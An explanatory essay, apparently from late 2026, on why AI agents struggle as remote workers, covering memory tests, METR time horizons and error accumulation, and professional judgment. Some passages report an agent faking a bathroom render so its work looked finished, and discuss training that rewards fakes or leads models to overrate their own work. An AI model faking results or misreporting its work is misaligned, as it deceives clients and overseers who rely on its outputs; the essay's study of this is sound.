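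Hendrycks and colleagues treat memory and continual learning as one problem. They label continual learning a problem of memory storage, and say that models have "amnesia" because they cannot continually learn. Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom co-wrote the definition, use "continual learning" as another name for the component. But the tests mostly measure recall. The dataset procedure comes closest to testing whether a model can learn a skill, but it only requires the model to repeat steps that someone taught it. None of the storage tests measures whether the model's hundredth cleaned-up dataset is better than its first, so a model could earn all ten points and still have the problem Patel describes.

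One test elsewhere on the scale comes closer to his complaint. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as color or shape, and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without warning, so the test-taker has to discover each rule from this feedback and drop it when it stops working. The test is worth one point, under on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 didn't earn it. The test doesn't involve long-term memory, since everything happens in one session. The result fits the later finding by Asawa and colleagues that agents often keep a belief after feedback shows that it is wrong.

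Remembering a client's address is a much smaller problem than learning continually as a person does, and a text file can do it. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering can probably fix most of GPT-5's other weaknesses, but that storage needs a breakthrough, perhaps one as large as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. They mean something like a person's capacity for continual learning, possibly through lasting changes to the weights. On that basis, Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

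### Whether the zero follows from the rules

The obvious objection is that the evaluators took away the files, e-mail archives and databases that agents have at work. An office worker who lost their diary, inbox and notes would also struggle to say what a client asked for a week ago. The worker would score above zero, but nobody would base a hiring decision on the result.

The evaluators' rules are also inconsistent. The evaluators let GPT-5 write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses its strength in writing to make up for its weakness in reasoning, but they don't let it keep notes from one day to the next. Both are notes the model writes for itself, so it isn't clear why only one is allowed. Cost doesn't justify the difference, because long chains of reasoning are expensive too.

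Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", meaning the use of a strong ability to compensate for a very weak one. Their main example is using working memory in place of long-term storage by putting everything a model might need, such as a whole program's code, into a huge context window. They argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and doesn't scale to tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

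Their other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. They think this hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no private memory that grows with experience. The search can also cover private documents, but in their view looking up facts in a database can't replace a memory that supports learning and personalization.

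This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that a chatbot has a human kind of memory because it recalls a user's birthday. Psychologists likewise forbid notes in memory tests, because otherwise they would be testing the notes. But an employer doesn't care whether a worker remembers the client's wishes or looks them up, as long as the work reflects them. The claim that workarounds break down over weeks is about performance, so only tests with the workarounds switched on can settle it.

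Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, that the parts may be impossible to separate, and that testing a model alone reveals less about the product people use. They acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator, and that a history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet. They say people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

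The software's rules for what to keep can greatly affect an agent's performance. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The result is some of the best evidence that keeping information matters. But it concerns reasoning from earlier in the same task rather than instructions from last week, and the improvement came from changing the software without changing the model's weights.

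*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates CHC theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from later choices about how to adapt the tests and weight the scores. Whether to let a machine use its notes during a test is one of those later choices, so the evidence for CHC theory in people can't settle it.

### What a zero means for employment

Hendrycks and colleagues define human-level AI, not economically valuable AI, so their score isn't meant to measure employability. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that would make human labor obsolete. They weighted the ten abilities equally because they didn't know which matter most in AI systems. A model that scores zero on storage therefore loses ten points, but the share of available work it can't do as a result could be more or less than a tenth.

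They also warn that the total score can be misleading, because a model with 90% overall and zero for storage would still be badly impaired. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) looks at other ways of averaging the scores.

A score that describes a model accurately may still be a poor guide to how it will do at work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that using a score to predict something requires evidence from new cases of the thing predicted. In its example, researchers ranked language models by their results on human psychological tests, and the ranking didn't match the models' behavior on related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves caution that this may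 not hold for AI. Scores for only two models are also too few to check how well the scale predicts success at work.

The few available comparisons suggest that the scale is a poor predictor, at least for freelance projects. GPT-5 scored 57% on it, but automated less than 2% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. By July 2026, the best agent's rate had risen to 15.8%. If that agent's weights were fixed in use, as most agents' are, it would still have scored about zero for memory storage. Agents would then have become several times better at freelance work without improving at what Hendrycks and colleagues call the most significant bottleneck. This counts against memory as the main limit on freelance work, though not on permanent jobs.

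A zero does mean that the model will start Tuesday with nothing from Monday unless a person or the scaffold supplies it. This hardly matters for translating unrelated documents that each come with their own instructions, but it matters a great deal for an account manager, who has to know what the company promised a client in March, which promises it has since changed, and what annoyed the client. To give an agent that job, the employer would need software that saves this information and retrieves it at the right time. The test can't measure how well that would work, because the model's tools are switched off.

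## The case that agents fail because errors build up over long tasks

An agent that remembered every instruction would still make a poor employee if it kept making mistakes and didn't notice them. Suppose each step of a job has a 99% chance of going right, and one wrong step ruins the job. The agent will then finish a 100-step job with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right will finish about 90% of the time, though the two would be hard to tell apart after watching them for a few minutes.

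Accumulated errors could explain why an agent does very well in a demonstration and then fails at real work, even if it has every skill the work needs. If cutting a podcast episode takes 300 steps, an agent that gets 99.9% of them right still ruins about one episode in four. With an error rate of $e$ per step, an agent has an even chance of getting through about $0.69/e$ steps, which is 69 steps at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of job the agent can handle, so agents might progress from hour-long jobs to month-long ones without any breakthrough in learning or memory.

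### Toby Ord's half-life

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute that a task would take a person, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If $h$ is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

and the longest task it completes with probability $q$ is $t_q = h \log_2(1/q)$. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, has an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of only 35 minutes. Few podcast hosts would keep an editor who ruined one episode in five, so the two shorter horizons say more about employment than the 40 hours does.

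Agents often recover from mistakes, whereas in the model the first mistake ends the task in failure. An agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and try again. If an agent errs on a fraction $e$ of steps and corrects a fraction $c$ of those errors before it delivers the work, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $(1 - e(1-c))^n$. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and corrects nine errors in ten does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and corrects none.

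Because mistakes can be fixed, the failure rate also needn't stay constant during a task. An editor who plays back the whole episode at the end can still fix a mistake from hours earlier, so the risk of failure may drop as the work goes on. It may also rise, because an agent that misses an early mistake may build a lot of later work on it.

By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Other analysts had fitted Weibull curves, $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$, to agents' results. Here $s$ sets the time scale, and the shape $\kappa$ is 1 for a constant failure rate and below 1 for a falling one. Zhao cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Each shape has different implications for a worker with a 50% horizon of 40 hours:

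| Shape $\kappa$ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 400-hour task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (constant rate) | 12.9 hours | 35 minutes | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 11.4 hours | 22 minutes | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 6.0 hours | 2 minutes | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 1.9 hours | under 2 seconds | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling failure rate means more success on very long tasks but more failure on short ones. So if Ord's second view is right, an agent with a one-week horizon is less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts. These curves become unrealistic when extended too far. The last row, for example, implies that skilled people become unreliable after two seconds.

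The human estimate also matters for deciding what success rate is good enough. People often fail at very long tasks, so it may be unfair to demand the same success rate from an agent at every length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a blog post with a deliberately absurd title, argues that horizons at a fixed success rate therefore probably understate how fast agents are catching up with people. It accepts that its horizon estimates are sensitive to how well the human testers performed.

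### How METR measures a time horizon

The data behind these curves come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Each task usually gets about four attempts, and METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

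METR then runs each agent on each task, normally six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. If $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, METR fits a logistic curve:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it equals $\log 4$, which is $2^{(\alpha - \log 4)/\beta}$.

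Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement of reliability. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that if a new model gets better at tasks that earlier models seldom solved, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

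A horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The professionals in METR's tests have never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### A horizon of about a working week

In early 2025 the leading model had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that summer, and by January 2026 the record was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that month that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40. Two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that guess much too conservative, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% interval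 for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR updated its results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models still did worse than people on the open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. Cotra had given a one-in-five chance to a horizon of 40 hours, which is around a working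 week.

If growth continues at this pace, low reliability mostly delays when agents can do long tasks. Under Ord's original model, an agent's 80% horizon will reach 40 hours about six months after its 50% horizon does, and its 99% horizon will reach 40 hours about 22 months after. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But the delay is longer if the failure rate falls during a task. With a shape parameter of 0.6, the 99% horizon would lag the 50% horizon by about three years.

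The evidence from freelance work is mixed. Between late 2025 and July 2026, agents' automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose several-fold, and their horizons also grew several times longer. But models improved in many other ways over those months, so this is weak evidence that longer horizons raised the automation rate. Success on the index also doesn't fall as projects get longer, which is hard to explain if agents fail mainly because errors build up.

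### How far to trust the estimates

The growth rate of time horizons is much more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as one tester typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

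METR's own corrections have had a similar effect. When it moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models and found that most stayed within their earlier margins of error. Fixing a modeling mistake in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. METR (2026) explained that the results had become more sensitive to modeling choices because models were close to solving all the tasks.

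*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's earlier data and finds that they match it about equally well but give very different forecasts.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, asked in October 2026 whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. They used METR's earlier set of 228 tasks and results from 26 AIs. METR fits a logistic curve, on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it, and let the effect of a doubling vary. Their model predicted held-out results better. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,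 although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The flat stretch is a problem for the idea that errors build up. In Ord's original model, an agent with a 30-minute horizon would complete 95% of 2-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute tasks. If tasks of both lengths are about equally hard for AI, something other than length must cause most of the failures in that range.

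### Whether failures build up during a task

METR's curves compare different tasks, so they can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes during any one task. Suppose half the tasks of every length suit an agent well, giving it a half-life of 100 hours, and the other half suit it badly, giving it a half-life of one hour. Its failure rate stays constant throughout each task. It will complete about 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of 10-hour tasks and 44% of 20-hour tasks. The success rate falls little between 10 and 20 hours because the agent fails almost all of the badly suited tasks at both lengths, so most of its successes are on the others. An agent that became more careful after the tenth hour of a task could produce the same small drop.

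Zhao proves that this problem is general. Any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less, on Zhao's scale, could come from either a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or tasks on which the failure rate rises. Ord's second conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the curves he based it on, however accurate they are.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, rather than about two-thirds.

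The two sorts of failure need different remedies. If an agent makes random mistakes, its employer can run it several times and compare the results. But if it fails the same task six times in a row, a seventh attempt will probably fail too. The agent may lack a skill the task needs, or misread the instructions the same way each time.

Zhao uses this idea to test whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, completing a one-hour task four times in a row is as hard as completing a four-hour task once. The 50% horizon should then shrink by a factor of four if METR counted a task as solved only when an agent succeeded four times out of four. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that it shrank by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. A 40-hour horizon would fall to about 17 hours, instead of the 10 hours expected at a constant rate.

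This result could mean that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if early mistakes led to later ones. It could also mean that the time humans take is only a loose measure of difficulty, so an agent nearly always solves some tasks of a given length and almost never solves others. Zhao can't rule out either explanation, partly because the result for newer models depends on how METR obtained the human times. The second seems more likely to account for most of the effect, because human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch. To settle the question, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

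The spread in difficulty makes the 80% horizon especially uncertain. An employer might want to know how well an agent will do on a typical task of a given length, or what share of all tasks of that length it will complete. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which switching from one question to the other changed the 80% horizon about tenfold.

### Long projects that succeeded

In 2026 agents finished some projects so long that even a low rate of uncorrected errors should have ruined them. Jarred Sumner described one in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). With one engineer supervising, Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig source was about 535,000 lines long. If Claude had averaged one fatal error per 100,000 lines and nobody had caught any, the project would have had less than a 1% chance of success.

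The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the AI company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had produced a version of the proof that a computer can check. The work took 24 days, and the agents exposed errors in the published proof, most of them minor.

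Both projects had checks that caught mistakes. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, and the Rust compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code. A programmer can also run the old and new versions of a program on the same input and compare the results. In the earlier formula, $c$ was close to 1, so the agents could make many mistakes as long as they kept fixing the ones these checks found. Task length alone is therefore no longer much of an obstacle where a quick and strict check exists.

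These successes are weaker evidence about long jobs in which every step depends on the last. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could solve them in parallel. A proof made of many separate lemmas or a program made of many files can partly be divided this way. METR's example of a long task is fixing a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault, and the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. People also directed the agents in both projects, so neither shows that an agent could direct such a job by itself.

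### Unreliable work on short tasks

The best models sometimes fail at short, easy questions, which should almost never happen if errors mattered mainly because they build up. Kelly and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question.

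The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at easy work. But it does show that models can be unreliable even without a long chain of steps. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. An agent that misreads one picture in 30 would misread at least one frame in almost every episode it edited. Longer tasks would fail more often, as the diagnosis predicts, but the remedy would be better visual perception.

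Simulated businesses come closer to a remote worker's job because an agent has to keep making sensible decisions for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee are all easy, but a full run took more than 20 million tokens. Even the best models of early 2025 had runs that collapsed. An agent might misread a delivery schedule, conclude that its stock had gone missing and never resume running the business.

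Those models are obsolete, but how they failed is still useful evidence. The agents made a small mistake and then kept acting on it, which is close to what you would expect if errors build up over long tasks. They weren't simply forgetting, because the collapses showed no clear connection with when the context window filled up.

In a second version of the test, which Andon Labs published in November 2025, agents started with $500 and ran the business for a simulated year. The leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, finished with about $5,500 on average, whereas Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. By then the best agents could stay on task for the full simulated year, but they lost most of the possible profit through mediocre buying and pricing. Making them more reliable without improving their strategy would only have made those mediocre decisions more consistent.

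### Reliability on real assignments

The largest gap is between METR's tests and the work that AI companies give their own models. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on assignments from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with those METR's trend predicts for the same models. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's other ratios imply that the actual horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

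Naam's predictions are less reliable than METR's measurements because he converted the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into horizons. Some real assignments may also be impossible, perhaps because the agent can't access a file it needs. If one in six is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 96% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon will look very short even if task length hardly affects its success rate. But these problems probably don't explain all of a gap this large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

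A defender of the diagnosis could say that errors build up in real assignments because nothing catches them. In the half-life model, a check that catches 97% of errors makes an agent's horizon 33 times longer, so losing such a check would be enough to explain OpenAI's gap. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but it fits the successes with Bun and the 15,000-page proof. If it is, developers would need to make agents better at finding their own mistakes without an outside check. In a podcast episode, those mistakes include a joke that falls flat and an answer that goes on too long.

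## The case that agents lack judgment and professional taste

Some people think agents fall short as remote workers mainly because they can't judge work against a standard that nobody has fully written down. For example, no program can reliably detect a flat joke in an episode the way a compiler detects many kinds of faulty code, so an editor watches the episode and compares it with such a standard. On this view, an agent follows the brief, sees nothing wrong with the result, and delivers something the client won't accept.

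In one Remote Labor Index (RLI) project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, which is pointed at both ends. Claude Fable 5, the best agent in the July 2026 results, made a much better ring than earlier agents. The Center for AI Safety still called it unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone had a "low-effort rounded" design. Few clients would mention prongs in a brief, since they expect a jeweler to get them right.

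### Why training favors work that a program can check

AI companies teach agents many of their skills by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a practice problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common version, if $k$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, training strengthens attempt $i$ in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average:

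$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j.$$

If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method needs many scores that separate good attempts from slightly worse ones.

This method of scoring many attempts at a practice problem works very well for proofs but badly for video editing. Arora, a researcher who is developing an AI proof assistant, told Physics World that mathematical answers are so clearly true or false that software may soon replace the people who label solutions as correct. A producer would need about six months of full-time work to watch and score a thousand versions of an hour-long episode, and that would cover only one practice problem.

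A developer could use a cheaper grader, but cheap graders make mistakes. Suppose the grader's score is

$$\hat r = r + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $r$ is the true quality, $\varepsilon$ is random error and $b$ is a bias, such as a liking for flashy captions. Over many attempts the random errors mostly cancel out. The bias doesn't, so the model learns to add flashy captions, and more training makes this worse.

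Patel argued earlier that companies can't train agents on tasks they can't repeat thousands of times. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, he adds that they can't easily train what they can't score, because a benchmark and a training environment are basically the same thing. His extreme example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Lagrange first suspected that symmetry was the right way to study whether certain equations have a general formula for their solutions, but he didn't solve the problem. About fifty years later, Galois developed the idea much further, but the academy rejected his papers. Mathematicians took roughly a century to agree on the idea's value. Using the academy's verdict as a training reward would have discouraged one of the best ideas in mathematics.

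This argument explains why agents might be much better at proofs than at editing, but it doesn't show that they must be bad at editing. Before reinforcement learning, models also learn from text that includes many reviews, style guides and arguments about what makes good work.

### Knowing a standard and applying it

A model can know a professional standard without being able to apply it. It might explain that a cut in a video often works best during a movement, yet fail to notice that a cut in an episode comes half a second late. It might also notice the late cut in another editor's episode but leave the same fault in its own. Clients mostly need editors who can judge their own work, because otherwise the client has to judge it.

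Exams and written questions mainly test whether a model knows professional standards. To test whether it can apply them, researchers have to ask it to judge or produce real work.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's update of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a good test of judgment because an evaluation can run without errors and still measure nothing anyone wants to know. The researchers are also the people who would use the result.

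METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. But METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can hold if a design can meet METR's bar for competence and still not be worth running. An employer would get little from such a design today, but the improvement within a year is a reason not to expect the weakness to last.

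In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a test of this kind in September, during ten working days of testing Opus 5.5 before its release. One of the five tasks METR (2026) lists for that evaluation is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which draws on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Philosophy has no answer key, so ratings have to serve as the standard. If a model's scores differ from those ratings, the model may be reasoning badly, or its scores may reflect a view that some good philosophers share. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

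The weaker results that OpenAI reported that week on its employees' real assignments also support this view, because those assignments are harder to verify than METR's original tasks. Naam adds that from June to October, the length of real assignment that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than expected from METR's trend. This slow growth would make sense if training mostly improves performance on work that a program can check. Errors that build up over long tasks would explain it less well, since many of the failed assignments seem to have been short. But employees may leave important information out of their requests, which would make them hard even for a model with excellent judgment.

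### An AI judge for freelance work

The RLI team ran into the problem of judgment when it built an AI judge to save on human grading, which gets expensive as the number of agents grows. The judge was itself an agent, built on a leading model. It opened the tested agent's files and the professional's files in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the tested agent's work.

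The team then calibrated the judge on four earlier agents, choosing a single cutoff that made it accept about the same share of their work as people had, 3.3%. At that cutoff, the judge accepted far more of two newer models' work than people did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

Across 240 projects, the judge accepted 43 pieces of GPT-5.5's work (17.9%), while people accepted 15 (6.25%). People must therefore have rejected at least 28 of the 43 pieces the judge accepted, or about two-thirds. A developer who trained GPT-5.5 with this judge's verdicts as the reward would mostly be rewarding work that clients would turn down.

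The judge did rank the models well, with a correlation of 0.90 between its order and the order from human ratings. But ranking models is much easier than judging a single piece of work, because mistakes on individual projects partly cancel out across the index. A judge can also rank models correctly while passing far too much of their work. The Center for AI Safety therefore considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress but still relies on people for the automation rate.

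The Center attributes the judge's errors to poor use of professional software, which also holds back the agents that the judge grades. For example, a judge could discover that GPT-5.5 had faked its bathroom render only by opening the 3D project. Such hidden faults would also explain why the calibration failed. If earlier agents' bad work mostly looked bad, a cutoff could separate it from the good work. Newer agents' work looks better, so its remaining faults are more often ones the judge can't find.

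### Why agents overrate their own work

In the Center's tests, agents were also often too optimistic about their work and rarely examined it critically. The team therefore added a second agent as a critic. After the first agent produces a deliverable, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares everything with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the deliverable until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

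The Center found that this loop improved the work, but didn't publish the size of the effect. The loop probably helps in part because the worker's context window is full of its own plans and commands. If the worker has told the software to fade out the music, it may treat the fade as done and never check the ending. A critic without that history has to look at the file. Training could also lead a model to overrate its own work, since pointing out faults earns it nothing if the grader gives full marks to anything that looks finished.

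If workers improve when a critic points out their faults, then models must know more about professional standards than they apply to their own work. That's encouraging, because a developer can add a critic without any advance in training. But people still rejected about 84% of Fable 5's projects with the critic in place, so either the critic missed the faults or the worker couldn't fix them.

The loop may also have made the AI judge's errors worse. An agent that revises its work until an AI critic approves it will tend to fix the flaws an AI can detect and leave the rest. If the earlier agents worked without a critic, this could partly explain why the judge overrated only the newer ones.

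### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programming has some of the best automatic checks of any profession, so it's a good place to see how much those checks miss. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), agents' code at that time often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. A program can work correctly and still be hard to read, duplicate code that already exists, or change ten files when one would do.

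Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to measure whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, would accept an agent's code. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They set standards for correctness, tests, style and staying within the scope of the request. Some standards are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed even one of them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other gets a weighted score for how well it meets the standards.

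Cognition, which created the test and sells a coding agent called Devin, released a harder version of the test in October. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the maintainers' own solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than in the previous version, and the grading emphasizes thoroughness more. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newer model scored 49.1%.

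Fable 5.2's overall score of 49.1% isn't the share of its solutions that maintainers would accept. A solution can clear every blocker and still lose points on style, so the share without a serious fault is probably higher. If the overall score is a simple average over tasks, that share can't be lower than 49.1%, because no solution can score more than 100%. A model that clears the blockers on half of these deliberately difficult tasks has quite a lot of professional judgment, at least about code.

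Cognition says that models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints, and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. Only the last is clearly a lack of judgment. An agent that violates an unstated constraint might have poor taste, but it might also have had no way to know the constraint existed.

### Mathematics beyond proof

AI has made its most famous discoveries in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but producing such answers is only part of a mathematician's work. Ord argues in his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that mathematicians also have to find questions worth answering and sometimes invent new fields, and that there is very little evidence that AI can do either.

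Good questions are hard to find because there are so many possible ones. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would need longer than the life of the stars to find an interesting one by trying them all. Being able to recognize a good question wouldn't help enough, because there isn't time to look at all the bad ones. Mathematicians somehow go almost straight to the good ones. Ord points out that nobody has a good benchmark for this skill, so developers also lack a reward for training it.

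He also measures how much a question contributes. Writing out a theorem takes some number of bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question is a single bit, so

$$I(\text{question}) = I(\text{theorem}) - 1.$$

If a theorem takes 100 bits to write down, 99 of them are already in the question. This illustrates how much information a good question contains, but it doesn't measure the effort needed to answer it. Fermat wrote his last theorem in the margin of a book, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

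A video editor faces a similar search. There are about $10^{64}$ ways to choose 60 clips for an episode from 300 clips of raw interview footage, before deciding on their order. Better judgment alone is therefore not enough, because even an agent that could judge episodes perfectly would still have to come up with a good one without watching most of the others.

Patel accepts Ord's description of mathematics, in which AI can't ask powerful questions or found new fields. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, so Patel argues that the ability matters less than Ord's readers might think, and even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred proofs. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes a model better, and they can measure that.

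Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with Patel's example. Mathematicians prize solving open problems partly because it's the easiest way to verify that someone has done something new and interesting. But people have already used their judgment to choose the famous problems, so an AI's success on one shows how much it can do after that choice has been made.

Whether Ord's argument applies to a remote worker depends on the job. A client who wants a bug fixed or a contract translated has already chosen the task, so Patel's reply applies. An editor, a brand strategist or a researcher is paid largely for choosing what to do, so Ord's argument is stronger for those jobs.

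### Whether agents can learn taste from people

Developers can train taste even when no program can check it, because people can compare two pieces of work. In a standard method, raters look at pairs of results and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model to give each result a score $s$, so that the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

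That second model can score millions of new attempts without more human work. It doesn't need a definition of taste, but it will miss whatever the raters missed. If the raters looked only at the bathroom picture, the model would learn to reward fakes.

An AI company could easily afford to collect expert judgments for a large profession, though not for each podcast host's personal taste. The first version of FrontierCode, for example, took maintainers at least 6,000 hours, at 40 hours for each of its 150 tasks. That is about three years of full-time work for one person.

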